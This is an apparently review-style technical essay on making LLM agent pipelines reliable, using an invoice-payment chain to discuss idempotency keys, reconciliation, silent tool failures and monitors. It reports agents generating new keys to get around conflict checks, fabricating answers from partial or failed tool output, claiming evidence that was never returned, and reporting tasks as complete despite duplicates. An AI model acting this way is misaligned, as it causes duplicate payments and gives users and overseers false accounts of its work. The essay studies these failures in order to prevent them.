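Letting the model supply the key isn't reliable either. In a pilot with 17 cases and one small model, Trofimov and Novikov required a key for each operation, and the model often gave a new key to an operation it was repeating. Three times the software reported a conflict with completed work, and each time the model got around it with another new key. Larger models reuse keys much more consistently. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, ran nine models through 25,930 simulated episodes with faults in the tools. Agents repeated 432 delayed requests with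 the original key, and none of these retries caused a duplicate. In two other cases an agent made up a new key for the retry, for instance by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both retries caused duplicates.

Even when the right key is in the prompt, a model may choose a different one. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, gave models a single decision to make after a tool call had timed out. The prompt contained the original key and explained why repeating the request with it was safe. Some versions also showed an extra key that offered no protection. Without the extra key, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reused the original in 40 of 40 decisions. The results changed with the label on the useless key:

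| Label on the useless key | Retried with the original key | Retried with the useless key | Left the matter unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 18 of 40 |

Three more phrasings that called it a recovery key led to 27 correct decisions out of 120, compared with 113 out of 120 for three neutral phrasings. Two related models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, reused the original key in every decision under every label. The experiment used four invented software tasks with the models' reasoning switched off, so it doesn't show how often this mistake occurs in practice. But a tool log could easily contain keys from several operations, and a label that seems harmless to a programmer may lead a model to choose the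 wrong one.

Keeping the model out of the decision is safer. The harness can build the key from whatever identifies the debt, here the supplier number and the invoice number, with an instalment number if the company pays in parts. It should also save the complete request and resend it unchanged, since a receiver may reject an old key with new contents. *Mnemosyne* (2026), a system for validating actions that agents propose, similarly ties each payment to an obligation, such as the deposit for a hotel booking, and refuses a duplicate payment for that obligation even if the agent supplies a new key for the payment company. A key built this way can still change if the data is extracted incorrectly, for example if step 2 runs again and reads invoice 4471 as 4417.

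### Checking before retrying

The harness can also look in the accounting system for the payment before sending another request. Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, call this verify-before-retry. They placed a layer of code around each tool that checks the outside system after an unclear failure. The check has three possible answers:

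- **Done:** the code reports success and sends nothing.
- **Not done:** the code repeats the request with the same key.
- **Unknown:** the code waits and checks again if it has attempts left. Otherwise it reports a failure.

The check has to cover the full result. In the study's invoice task, a row had to exist in the table and contain the right invoice number and amount, because an interrupted write can leave a row half empty.

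The researchers compared this method with blind retries in 300 runs, 25 for each combination of method, task and fault rate. The two tasks were recording an invoice and activating a customer's account. At the highest of the three fault rates, the simulator made 35 per cent of calls time out and also injected delayed updates, partial writes and conflicts.

| Task and fault rate | Success, blind retry | Success, check first | Duplicates, blind retry | Duplicates, check first |
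|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Customer, medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Customer, high | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Invoice, low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Invoice, medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
| Invoice, high | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

A test that checks only the final state can miss repeated side effects, as the invoice rows show. With blind retries at the highest fault rate, 96 per cent of runs ended with a correct invoice record, yet 76 per cent had repeated a side effect.

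The comparison makes the new method look somewhat better than it is, because the blind-retry agent was instructed not to check and not to use keys. Few engineers would give an agent those instructions for a payment. With only 25 runs per combination, the reductions in duplicates on the customer task at low and medium fault rates could also be due to chance.

In a separate test on the customer task, Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues tried a version that checked but never retried. It succeeded in about 80 per cent of runs and produced duplicates in 20 per cent. The version that checked and then retried had 72 per cent success and 28 per cent duplicates, while blind retries had 58 per cent success and 42 per cent duplicates. The difference between the two versions that checked is small, but it suggests that most of the benefit came from checking.

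### Why a check can miss a payment

If the payment request is still in a queue when the harness checks, the accounting system correctly reports that no payment exists, the harness sends a second request, and both go through. In Li's simulations, the six strongest models were instructed to act exactly once. When the action had taken effect and only the confirmation was lost, they duplicated it in 0.5 per cent of episodes, as they usually checked first and found the completed action. When the original request was still on its way, the same models duplicated the action in 56 per cent of episodes.

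Li proves that checking alone can't solve this unless there is a known limit on how long a request can remain in progress. Until a slow request takes effect, every check returns the same answer as it would for a lost one. Any policy that always gets the invoice paid must eventually send a new request if the original was lost, so it will also send one if the original is very slow, and the invoice will be paid twice.

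Waiting helps if the longest possible delay is short and known. When delayed requests always took effect after 90 seconds, waiting 120 seconds before checking led to exactly one action in 99 per cent of episodes. When the delay ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour led to exactly one action in only 84 per cent of episodes, which lasted 50 minutes on average. With idempotency keys on every action and software that attached them automatically, exactly one action occurred in 94 per cent of episodes, and the average episode took a minute and a half.

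A check can also read outdated data. Email systems and search indexes, for example, may take minutes to show a new entry. When only the confirmation was lost and the agent checked before repeating the action, Li found duplicates in 13.4 per cent of episodes with delayed records and 0.8 per cent with up-to-date ones.

Liu and colleagues consider a retry justified if either the receiver guarantees that the same key will not produce a second effect, or there is evidence that the original attempt ended without an effect and can't take effect later. A search that finds no payment meets neither condition, so it should usually count as "unknown" rather than "not done".

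### Preventing duplicates and finding out what happened

A key can prevent a second payment without revealing whether the first one went through. According to Stripe's *Advanced error handling*, a payment may still have taken effect even if the request ends in a general server error. In version 1 of its API, Stripe stores that error as the result for the key, so each retry with the same key returns the same error. These retries won't pay the supplier twice, but they also won't show whether the chain should tell the accountant that the invoice is paid.

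The chain therefore also needs reconciliation, which means checking the outside system after an interruption to see whether an action took effect. Stripe advises customers to look up the payment, inspect the request in its control panel and use webhooks, the messages it sends when something changes in an account. It also suggests attaching the customer's own identifier, such as an invoice number, to each payment so that the customer can match a payment that turns up later to their records. If the outcome is still unknown after 24 hours, the customer should not retry with the old key or a new one, and should contact Stripe support if the records don't settle the question.

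Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, measured the difference between preventing duplicates and recovering. Xu built a program that carries out an agent's tool calls. It checks that each action is authorised, records it in a log called a ledger before sending it, and attaches a stable key. After a crash, it reconciles the ledger with the target system. It also seals the evidence of what happened against tampering. Xu compared this full design with three simpler ones and with versions that each lacked part of the protection. The tested actions were adding an alert, updating a support ticket and changing a case's status.

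The study ran 7,513 trials each on Windows and Linux, with ten kinds of fault, such as crashes before or after an action took effect, repeated requests and failed writes to disk. A separate record in the target system showed what had happened. In the 200 crash and replay comparisons where the outcome was known, the full design never repeated an effect, while each of the simpler designs repeated one in 117.

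With reconciliation switched off, the program still produced no duplicates, but it could not determine the outcome in any of the 100 known cases where it crashed after an action had taken effect. With reconciliation on, it resolved all 100. Later trials with lost or delayed replies showed the same pattern. Without the ledger, the action took effect in all 170 cases, but the program had no record that it had finished. Removing the ledger also reduced successful recoveries from 300 of 300 to 200 of 300.

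In the trials with lost or delayed replies, the simpler designs duplicated every alert and ticket update but no change of case status. The target accepted a status change only if the case was still in its earlier status, so it rejected the repeat. An accounting system could prevent duplicate payments in the same way by paying only invoices marked as open.

With all this protection, the full design ran at roughly one-seventh of the speed of the simplest one. It handled 3.0 actions a second against 20.6 on Windows, and 41.9 against 318.8 on Linux. This hardly matters for invoices, since three a second is more than ten thousand an hour. A more awkward problem is that the program needed a saved record as evidence before it would mark an action as complete. When Xu made the writing of that record fail, 75 of 100 actions remained unresolved.

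The results depend on the target system respecting the keys, which Xu's local database always did. The 200 comparisons reused 24 cases, so they are much weaker evidence than 200 different situations would be. Xu also replayed stored model responses instead of asking a model again, so the experiment did not test whether the keys would fail if the model reworded its response.

Reconciliation should cover payments that appear to have succeeded as well as those that timed out. A network can deliver one request twice without any error, and agents rarely notice the duplicates they cause. In Li's main experiment, the agent reported the task as completed in 90 per cent of the episodes with a duplicate. A daily comparison of the company's invoices with its bank statement could find these duplicates whatever the agents reported.

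### Undoing completed steps

Reconciliation sometimes shows that a step took effect but the run can't continue, or that a payment went out twice. The company then needs a compensating action, which offsets an earlier action, such as a refund for a payment or a correction for a mistaken message. Database researchers call a long task built from steps with compensating actions a saga. If a later step fails, the program runs the compensating actions for the completed steps, normally in reverse order.

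A refund doesn't fully undo a payment, since the supplier may take a week to return the €1,840. Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it. The refund is also a tool call with a side effect. It can time out just as the payment can, so it needs its own idempotency key.

The harness also has to know which steps took effect before it can undo them. In Trofimov and Novikov's recorded runs, when agents improvised after a partial failure that the database confirmed, their next actions did harm in 30 of 143 cases, or an estimated 24.6 per cent after adjusting for how the researchers chose the sample. Twenty of these cases involved duplicates. In four, the agent deleted data unrelated to the task, such as the contents of a shopping cart the user had filled before the run. In the other six, the agent made a new wrong change, such as ordering a product nobody had asked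 for.

Idempotency keys can't prevent most of those deletions and wrong orders, because there is usually no earlier request to match. Across the whole sample, including failures the database could not confirm, the damage remained at the end of the run in 49 of 51 harmful recoveries. Most of the runs came from older or smaller models, and only 9 of the 200 sampled cases involved models from 2026, so current agents may do better. Even so, it seems wise to write compensating actions in advance and limit each one to the records the failed run created. For instance, the refund tool in the invoice chain could accept only the identifier of a payment from the same run.

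### Services that accept no key

Many services offer no idempotency keys, and some offer them only in part. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) examines a checkout system that requires a key on its ordinary web interface but makes it optional on its Model Context Protocol interface. An agent using that protocol can therefore complete a purchase without a key, and repeating the request can charge the customer again.

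In Li's simulated services, only two of the eleven kinds of action that could cause duplicates accepted an idempotency key. When Li made all eleven accept one, the share of episodes with duplicates fell from 28 to 4 per cent. The change did not require a new model, because agents attached the available keys in 98 per cent of episodes.

A company that owns the receiving system can add the protection itself. AWS suggests database writes that succeed only if no matching record exists. If the accounting system permits just one payment record for each supplier, invoice and instalment, a second attempt fails even if the model words the request differently. This protection also doesn't expire after 24 hours.

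For an outside service with no such protection, AWS recommends an at-most-once setting with retries turned off. Before making the call, the software records that the step has started. If a crash interrupts the call, the software reports the interruption instead of running the step again, and a person can find out what happened. The engineer also has to turn off any automatic retries in the underlying libraries. When Li added the kind of automatic retry that many libraries use by default, the share of episodes with exactly one action fell from 72 to 50 per cent, because the library repeated the action before reporting any failure to the model.

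Asking a person can work better than relying on a poor check. When Li's simulated service gave agents no way to look up past actions, the strongest models asked a human operator in 87 per cent of the faulty episodes and caused duplicates in 13 per cent. When they could look up past actions, they mostly relied on the result and caused duplicates in around 30 per cent. The simulated operator always had the right answer, but a real one, such as an accountant with a backlog of invoices, may not.

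How much protection a step needs depends on the harm a duplicate would do. The invoice chain could resend the notification in step 6 after a timeout, since a second email wastes only a few seconds of the accountant's time. If the payment in step 5 times out and the accounting system doesn't accept an idempotency key, the chain should stop and alert someone to check whether the payment went through.

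## The case that the worst failures look like success: empty, partial and stale outputs

Unlike a payment that times out, many failures produce no error signal. A model can return a blank answer with a normal status, and a supplier lookup can return an empty list because the database did not recognise a word in the query. The chain then continues as if the step had worked, without triggering its retries or circuit breakers.

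Engineers who focus on silent failures argue that these do the most damage. If the contract archive returns an error, the chain stops and the company pays the invoice a day late, but if it returns last year's contract with status "ok", the company pays the wrong amount and may never find out. They propose turning silent failures into signalled ones, which the rest of the chain can already handle.

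### Blank answers from a model

The provider sends a short code with the model's text to show why the model stopped writing. Anthropic calls this code a stop reason, and Google calls it a finish reason. The response usually has HTTP status 200, the web's standard code for success, even if it contains no text.

A limit on length can cause blank answers. Many current models write hidden reasoning before their visible answer, and both count towards the token limit that the customer sets. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for programmers, a model can reach the limit before it has written anything visible, and the customer still pays for the reasoning. *Responses API* (2026), a post on OpenAI's developer forum, reports that with a limit of 400 tokens, GPT-5.2-Codex returned blank answers five times out of five at high reasoning effort, two out of five at medium and none at low.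 Even with a limit of 800 tokens, a one-sentence request at high effort produced only blanks.

These limits were very low, and OpenAI recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens to begin with. But a company could easily run into the problem when it changes models. A 500-token limit that is generous for extracting five fields from an invoice is far too small if the new model reasons first. The blanks may also be intermittent. *Silent empty generations from gpt-oss-120b, how I tracked it down* describes blanks that could not be reproduced on demand and that stopped after the limit was raised and the reasoning effort lowered.

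Safety filters are another cause. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* explains that when a safety classifier stops an answer, the refusal arrives as an ordinary HTTP 200 response. OpenAI's *Cancel a response* lists the token limit and a content filter as the two possible reasons for an "incomplete" response. Google Cloud's *Class FinishReason (1.153.1)* says that a blocked answer from Google's models has no content if the program receives the text as the model writes it.

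A model can also return an empty response after a successful tool call. Anthropic says that Claude sometimes ends its turn with two or three tokens and no content, typically after a tool result. One cause is a harness that adds its own text after every tool result. That text appears in the conversation as a user message, and the model ends its turn to follow the pattern. In the invoice chain, this could happen just after the accounting system has confirmed the payment. If the harness treated the empty response as a failure and reran the step, only the idempotency key would prevent a second payment.

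### Reading the stop signal

A harness that looks only at the text treats all these blanks alike, although they need different responses:

| Stop signal and content | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Token limit, no text | Hidden reasoning used up the allowance | Raise the limit or ask for less reasoning |
| Token limit, half a tool call | The allowance ran out in the middle of the request | Discard the fragment and repeat with a higher limit |
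| Refusal or content filter | A safety filter stopped the answer | Try another model or ask a person |
| Normal end, no text, after a tool result | The model treated its turn as complete | Correct the message history, or ask it to continue |
| Normal end, no text, no clear cause | A fault at the provider | Wait, change the request or switch models |
| No stop signal | The connection broke during the answer | Treat the answer as incomplete |

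Two of these rows have a normal stop signal, so the harness also has to check that there is some content and that it is the kind the step needs. OpenAI's models can write a short progress note before a tool call. For long runs, OpenAI recommends labelling each message as commentary or final answer, because without the label a program can mistake the note for the answer. A harness that fills a blank with the model's most recent earlier text could make the same mistake and record "I will now enter the payment" as the outcome of the payment step.

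### How a blank becomes a zero

Programmers often give a missing value a default so that their code doesn't crash. Anthropic's sample code does this: it handles five stop reasons by name, and in every other case returns the first piece of text or, if there is none, an empty string. The same page describes blank turns, which this code would return as empty strings.

Suppose step 2 of the invoice chain returns an empty string instead of a supplier name. Step 3 looks up the empty string and finds no match. The chain might then report that the invoice comes from an unknown supplier, which is plausible but false. By this point, nothing in the context shows that the model never read the invoice.

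The developer of Loud Camel, a service that helps academics promote their research, describes a silent failure in *When your LLM pipeline silently returns zero* (2026). A daily scan for one user scored a couple of dozen items and found none of them relevant. The model had reached its token limit partway through a structured answer. A repair function collected whatever name-value pairs it could find in the fragment and put them into a new object. The object had the right type but the wrong names, so the next piece of code recognised nothing in it and gave every item a score of zero. The same kind of failure then appeared in two other parts of the system, and it took four days to find because nothing raised an alarm.

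The developer's two remedies add almost no overhead. The parser, which turns the model's text into data, should return either the complete part of a truncated answer or nothing, never a rearranged fragment. The code that uses the data should check that it contains the expected identifiers before defaulting to zero. Logging that no items were scored because the response had an unexpected shape would have exposed the problem within minutes.

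### Why the same request may return the same blank

If a token limit, a filter or a badly built message history caused a blank output, resending the same request will probably produce another. For blank turns after tool results, Anthropic advises against resending the conversation unchanged, because the model has already treated its turn as complete. If correcting the history doesn't help, the harness should add a new user message asking the model to continue.

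Problems on the provider's side can cause empty responses for hours. Overskeid (2026) reported one such problem to Cognite, an industrial software company, in *Agent API returns empty responses (HTTP 200) on generation calls*. In one evening's tests, a long prompt came back empty all ten times, while a short one worked all 33 times. The length at which calls began to fail also fell during the evening. A prompt of 28,700 units succeeded early on, but an hour later one of 25,000 failed all twelve times. Retrying with backoff over a few seconds would not have helped that evening, though the same request might have worked earlier in the day.

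Users of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a similar experience. In *Empty response.text from Gemini 2.5 Pro, despite no safety and max_tokens issues*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Tatiane_Wu_Li described responses with a normal finish reason but no text. Exponential backoff and varying the start of the prompt did not help. Others reported the same problem, some of them for weeks, and Google staff replied that engineers were working on a fix. One user's code raises an error whenever the text is empty, which lets the harness detect the failure and stop or try something else.

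### Tools that answer a different question

Tools fail silently too, and here the output usually has some content. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, sent four requests to a commercial service that searches for people by job and company size. The requests differed only in how they expressed two filters, and the service marked all four as successful:

| Seniority | Number of employees | Records returned |
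|---|---|---|
| "vp" | "51,200" | 28,417 |
| "vice_president" | "51,200" | 0 |
| "vp" | "51-200" | 160,884 |
| "vp" | no filter | 160,884 |

The service writes the company size range from 51 to 200 with a comma and abbreviates "vice president" to "vp". Given the full title, it returned an empty list, as though companies of that size had no vice presidents. Given the range with a hyphen, it ignored the filter and returned companies of every size. Li and colleagues consider the second error more dangerous because an empty list may arouse suspicion, while 160,884 well-formed records look like an answer.

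They turned this comparison into a general test. For each filter, the test sends one request without the filter, one with a valid value and one with a slightly wrong value. If the wrong value returns the same result as the valid one, the service interpreted it correctly. If the wrong value returns no records although the valid one returned some, the service failed silently. If the wrong value returns the same result as the request without the filter, the service dropped the filter.

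Li and colleagues scored 219 such variations on services from 27 companies. The outcome depended on whether the tool's schema, the machine-readable description of the inputs it accepts, contained the rule that the request broke. When it did, the caller received an error in all 111 cases. When the rule appeared only in a sentence written for human readers, the request failed silently in 44 of 61 cases. Rules stated only in prose are common. In a public collection of 2,501 interface descriptions, 40.1 per cent had at least one such rule, and only 15.2 per cent of parameters had any rule that software could check.

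Of the 111 errors, 110 came from Monid, an intermediary through which the researchers sent their requests. Monid checks each request against the schema before passing it on. The finding is therefore much more about what a validator can do with a complete schema than about how careful the 27 companies are. The researchers disclose ties to Monid, but an ordinary validator from another supplier should give the same result.

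### What agents make of an empty list

Li and colleagues then gave twelve models everyday search tasks. One filter selected people by department, and its description gave only one example, "executive", of the eighteen or more accepted terms. Models asked to find information security staff tried terms such as "information security", "cybersecurity" and "infosec", none of which the service accepted. They missed on all 88 attempts. After the researchers listed the allowed values in the schema, the models missed on none of 89.

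If the schema lists the allowed values, the model can read them when it writes a request, and a validator can reject any other value and report the allowed ones. With the list in place, only 3 of 395 requests contained a value outside it.

Without the list, agents rarely recovered. In 94 complete runs that ended with an empty result, agents tried a different value in 11, or 12 per cent. They could only guess at synonyms, and they never guessed the accepted term. In 41 per cent of the 94 runs the agent told the user that no such people existed, though in about a third of those it added some caution, and in 12 per cent of the 94 it made up a figure. One agent answered from memory that five to seven million engineers work at American companies, without indicating that the search had returned nothing.

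The effect has limits. When the prose description listed every accepted term and the schema stayed the same, the models missed on only 9 of 178 attempts. Two other companies' services produced no silent empty results in 355 requests. One of them expected two-letter language codes, which the models already knew.

The other listed vehicle conditions as used or new but also accepted a code for certified pre-owned cars. When asked for certified cars, the models searched for used ones in all 23 attempts and returned 21 plausible but wrong results. The three-request test can't detect this error because the request was valid and the service carried it out correctly.

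An invoice chain could easily have the same problem. Suppose the supplier database uses the status "approved" but the model searches for "active" suppliers. The search returns an empty list, and an agent that concludes the supplier is new might create a second record for a company already on file, with whatever bank account the invoice gives.

### Letting the model report a failure

In the SilentProbe runs, the models had no sign that the tool had misinterpreted their requests. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested how much difference such a sign makes. They wrote 1,024 questions about records in invented company systems, such as an account balance or a stock level. The model had to call a tool, which never returned a usable value no matter how often the model called it. The main results cover the 688 questions that the tool could answer according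 to its description.

An answer counted as dishonest in two cases. Either the model gave a value that the tool's output couldn't support, or it declined for a false reason, such as a rule against discussing account balances. With a typical instruction to base the answer on the tool's output, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was dishonest in 14.10 per cent of answers. Nearly all of these were fabrications. The rate depended heavily on how the tool failed:

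| What the tool returned | Status | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|---|
| A redacted value | ok | 45.3% |
| Corrupted characters | ok | 23.3% |
| Outdated or expired data | ok | 18.6% |
| Data without the needed field | ok | 14.0% |
| An empty result | ok | 8.1% |
| Data cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |
| A server error | error | 0.0% |
| A timeout | error | 0.0% |

Repeating an unusable value as the answer also counted as fabrication. Some of the 45.3 per cent may therefore be answers such as "the balance is [REDACTED]". A person would notice the problem at once, but a program might miss it and copy the placeholder into the next request.

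Stale data is harder to notice, because a supplier's old bank account number looks as valid as the new one. The model can judge a record's age only if the tool includes a date.

The most effective remedy Sethi and colleagues tested was a single line that required the model to state, before answering, whether the retrieval had worked or failed, and listed the kinds of output that count as failed. The rate of dishonest answers fell from 14.10 to 0.87 per cent, with 92 answers improving and one getting worse. An instruction to verify the tool's output, without a way to declare failure, lowered the rate only to 6.54 per cent. The researchers conclude that a model needs a permitted alternative to answering. None of the nine agent frameworks they examined included instructions for the model on what to do when a tool fails.

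Software can also read the declaration easily. When the model declared a failure, the rest of its answer was honest more than 99 per cent of the time. It fabricated in nearly half of the cases where it left the declaration out, so a harness should treat a missing declaration as a failure.

The tool had failed in every question, so the experiment couldn't measure how often the line leads a model to reject a good result. The detailed tests also used one fairly old model, and a related model judged the answers. The large gap between signalled and silent failures is probably real, since it appeared under every prompt that the researchers broke down by failure type.

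### When a warning is not enough

A search tool has no natural way to report failure. It ranks passages by how well they match the query and returns the best few, even if none contains the answer. *Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) tests what happens when the tool reports failure instead. Agents answered 557 questions from an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages after the researchers had removed every passage with the answer. One version of the tool returned irrelevant passages as usual, and another returned a message that it had found nothing reliable.

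Three models, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5, mostly accepted the refusal. On average, the share of questions for which they admitted they didn't know rose from 24 to 84 per cent, and wrong answers fell from 65 to 11 per cent. The wording made a difference:

| What the search tool returned | "Unknown" answers |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant passages, no warning | 24.4% |
| Irrelevant passages with a low-confidence warning | 29.2% |
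| An empty list | 79.4% |
| A refusal with an explanation | 83.7% |
| The same, plus advice to rephrase or answer "unknown" | 92.5% |

The warning achieved little because the passages were still there to read. A refusal replaced them.

Other models largely ignored the refusal. Search-R1, a small model whose training never rewarded an answer of "unknown", kept answering and often claimed to have found evidence that the tool had not returned. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 answered from memory and were right without any supporting passage in 39 per cent of cases. An instruction in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context, worked better for these two but still produced "unknown" in only 17 per cent of cases. Memory can be useful for questions about Wikipedia topics but not for a supplier's current bank account, so the invoice chain shouldn't let the model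 decide whether to answer from memory.

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) supports keeping suspect data away from the model. Agents warned about a suspect result still gave a wrong answer 70.1 per cent of the time. A short prompt that allowed the answer "cannot be determined" reduced this to 18.2 per cent on average, but the rate ranged from 0 to 59 per cent across models. When the harness withheld the suspect value, 1.7 per cent of answers were wrong, and no model exceeded 4 per cent. Withholding doesn't recover the right value, so the chain still needs another way to get it.

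### Why partial data misleads most

Withholding a value works only if something has identified it as suspect, which is hardest when the tool returns part of the right data. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of scientific tools, uses the term "silent amplification" for cases where an agent treats partial output as complete evidence, which can turn a minor limitation in a tool into a serious error.

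Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, measured how often this happens. They built a test environment, RetryRealistic, with real files, databases and a local web server, and wrote 30 tasks of several steps each. They injected nine kinds of fault, each at a fixed point in the task, and designed every task to have another route to the answer. Four agents reached the right answer in 45.6 per cent of the 2,100 runs with faults, admitted they had no answer in 37.1 per cent, and stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 17.3 per cent.

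Agents fabricated answers most often when they received partial data, in 38.3 per cent of runs. In one case, an agent received half the rows, added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true total was $48,750. When the operating system denied access to a file, agents fabricated answers in 15.3 per cent of runs and reported the failure honestly in 78.1 per cent. The figure for partial data may be too low, because the fault left the tool's output unchanged in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred.

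To check that the content caused the difference, Kaynar and colleagues kept the tool and the timing of the fault the same and changed only what the tool returned:

| What the tool returned | Right answer | Fabricated answer | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| A message that the data was unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

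Empty results misled the agents much less than partial ones, and only slightly more than open refusals. Empty results can prompt an agent to look elsewhere, whereas partial data gives it something to calculate with.

This seems to contradict the experiment by Sethi and colleagues, in which truncated data caused few fabrications, but the two tests truncated data differently. In their test, the output broke off before the requested value, so the gap was visible. In RetryRealistic, the tool could return a well-formed table with half its rows missing.

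Agents seldom questioned partial or malformed data. In 91 per cent of runs with one of these faults, they repeated the affected call at most once. Instructing agents never to make up data lowered the overall fabrication rate from 17.3 to 13.7 per cent but didn't help with partial data, presumably because the agents did not detect that anything was missing. Removing written reasoning raised the fabrication rate to 25.6 per cent overall and from 38 to 52 per cent with partial data.

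### Checking the answer against the evidence

Kaynar and colleagues also built a monitor that checks the agent's work. A second, stronger model follows the run once an error has appeared and can send the agent advice. Before the agent delivers its final answer, the monitor applies a series of checks, most of them in ordinary code:

1. If the answer is a sum, average or count, code recalculates it from the rows the agent retrieved and objects if the results differ.
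2. For other values, code searches the tool outputs and objects if none of the main values in the answer appears there.
3. If the answer contains no value that code can check, the monitor asks the agent to restate its result.
4. For the remaining answers, a model checks whether the agent has answered the question it received.

The recalculation has to come before the search, because a correct total often appears in no tool output. After an objection, the agent can revise the answer and submit it once more, so a mistaken objection won't necessarily rule out a correct answer.

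With the monitor, right answers rose from 45.6 to 56.3 per cent of runs and fabrications fell from 17.3 to 10.8 per cent. Without the final model check, the figures were 54.7 and 13.4 per cent. The monitor added an average of 6.4 model calls per run to the agent's 11 steps. Some of the gain may come from a stronger model's advice.

The monitor helped least with partial data, where fabrications fell only from 38.3 to 32.1 per cent. It never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with this fault, because no error had appeared. Recalculation doesn't help either, because if an agent correctly adds up half the rows, code that adds up the same half gets the same total. Detecting the missing rows requires information from outside the data, such as the expected row count.

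The second check is also too lenient for payments. It rejects an answer only if none of the main values appears in a tool output, so an answer with the right invoice number and an invented amount would pass. The invoice chain should require a source for every field that goes into the payment.

### Results that cannot pass for something else

These findings suggest that each tool should report what kind of result it is returning. An empty list can mean that the database searched all its records and found no match, or that it never carried out the search. The supplier lookup could distinguish these outcomes as follows:

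| Status | What the tool adds | What the chain does |
|---|---|---|
| Found | The record and the date of its last update | Continues |
| None found | The filters that the database applied | Asks a person whether the supplier is new |
| Not retrieved | The reason, and whether a retry makes sense | Retries or stops |
| Partial | The number of records received and expected | Fetches the rest |
| Stale | The age of the record and the permitted age | Requests a fresh copy |

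If the database returned the filters it applied, that would expose an ignored one, like the company size in the SilentProbe example. If another company owns the database and it doesn't report its filters, the harness can run a control query. Li and colleagues suggest repeating a search that returned nothing, this time without the filter, to see whether there are any records to filter. The harness should not pass the result to the agent. One agent in their tests dropped the filter itself and received 42.6 million unfiltered records, which it could have reported as the answer.

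Fewer optional parameters also mean fewer chances for silent errors. When the researchers offered a tool with twenty parameters, two models always filled in one whose value wasn't available to them, such as a marker for the next page of results, and five others never did.

A format check can confirm that an amount is a number with two decimal places, but €1,340 and €1,840 would both pass. Checks on meaning compare the value with other data. Net amount and tax should add up to the total, the supplier number in the reply should match the one in the request, and the due date should not be earlier than the invoice date. If the invoice arrives as text, code can also check that the extracted amount appears in it. That would catch the misread €1,340 in step 2, unless the same figure appeared elsewhere in the email. These checks are designed for honest mistakes, and a sender who writes an email to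 deceive the model can make false figures agree with each other.

Finally, every step needs a way to report that it failed, including steps that the model does by itself. A strict output format can prevent this. If the extraction step must always return an amount, a model given an illegible scan can only produce valid output by inventing one. The format should therefore accept "not legible" for each field, and the harness should not start step 5 while any field that step needs has that value.

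### What false alarms cost

Every check will sometimes reject a correct result. An early version of the monitor by Kaynar and colleagues asked a model whether the final answer was fabricated. Of its 118 objections, 46 concerned wrong answers and 39 concerned correct ones. The model could not verify the answers, so it often guessed. The researchers therefore moved most of the work into code, but the code misread some tasks that asked for a converted total and objected to correct answers. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the finished monitor reduced fabrications by 6.9 percentage points, but it also reduced correct answers by 5.7 points.

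Detectors used to decide when a search tool should refuse have the same weakness. In their main experiment, Chandradevan and colleagues knew which questions had no answer in the index, but they also tested detectors that had to infer this. The most sensitive one used a language model to judge the retrieved passages. With Qwen3-32B on one of the two question sets, it made the tool refuse at least once on 74 per cent of the unanswerable questions, but also on 34 per cent of the answerable ones. The share of answerable questions answered correctly fell from 32 to 24 per cent. A detector that needed less compute, tuned to refuse few answerable questions, caught only 32 per cent of the unanswerable ones.

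False alarms matter more when real failures are rare. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 supplier lookups are silently wrong, and a check catches 90 per cent of these while rejecting 2 per cent of the good results. It raises about 38 alarms, of which 18 are real. If an accountant spends ten minutes on each alarm, catching one wrong lookup takes about 21 minutes of work. If better schemas reduce the wrong lookups to 2 in 1,000, the same check raises about 22 alarms, of which fewer than two are real, and catching one wrong lookup takes about two hours.

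It may still be worth spending two hours to stop a payment to the wrong account, but not to correct a typing error in a notification. A company can justify its strictest checks just before step 5, where an error becomes hard to undo. Elsewhere it can send a doubtful result back for one automatic revision, so that a false alarm uses a model call instead of an accountant's time.

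## The case for a second source: fallback models, substitute tools and reviewers

Rejecting a stale supplier record prevents a wrong payment, but the company still has to pay the invoice. If the fault is permanent, a retry only brings back the same record. Some engineers therefore use a second source, which can supply a result when the first fails. They also let several models vote on an answer, or have one agent review another's work. These methods help only if the second source tends to be right where the first is wrong.

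### Six fallbacks for one invoice

A fallback is a switch to another model, tool, procedure or person after a step fails. The invoice chain could use six:

| Fallback | Trigger | What the harness must carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Another provider of the same model | The first provider has an outage or keeps returning blank answers | The full context, the tool definitions and settings such as the token limit |
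| A different model | The first model's output keeps failing the checks | The original email, the verified results so far and a prompt tested on the new model |
| Another tool, such as a nightly copy of the supplier database | The main tool is down or returns only part of its data | The supplier number, the filters and the date of the copy |
| Fixed code that reads standard electronic invoices | The model can't extract the fields reliably | The original file, without the model's attempt |
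| A reduced service that checks invoices but holds payments | The accounting system is down | The approved payment request, its idempotency key and the due date |
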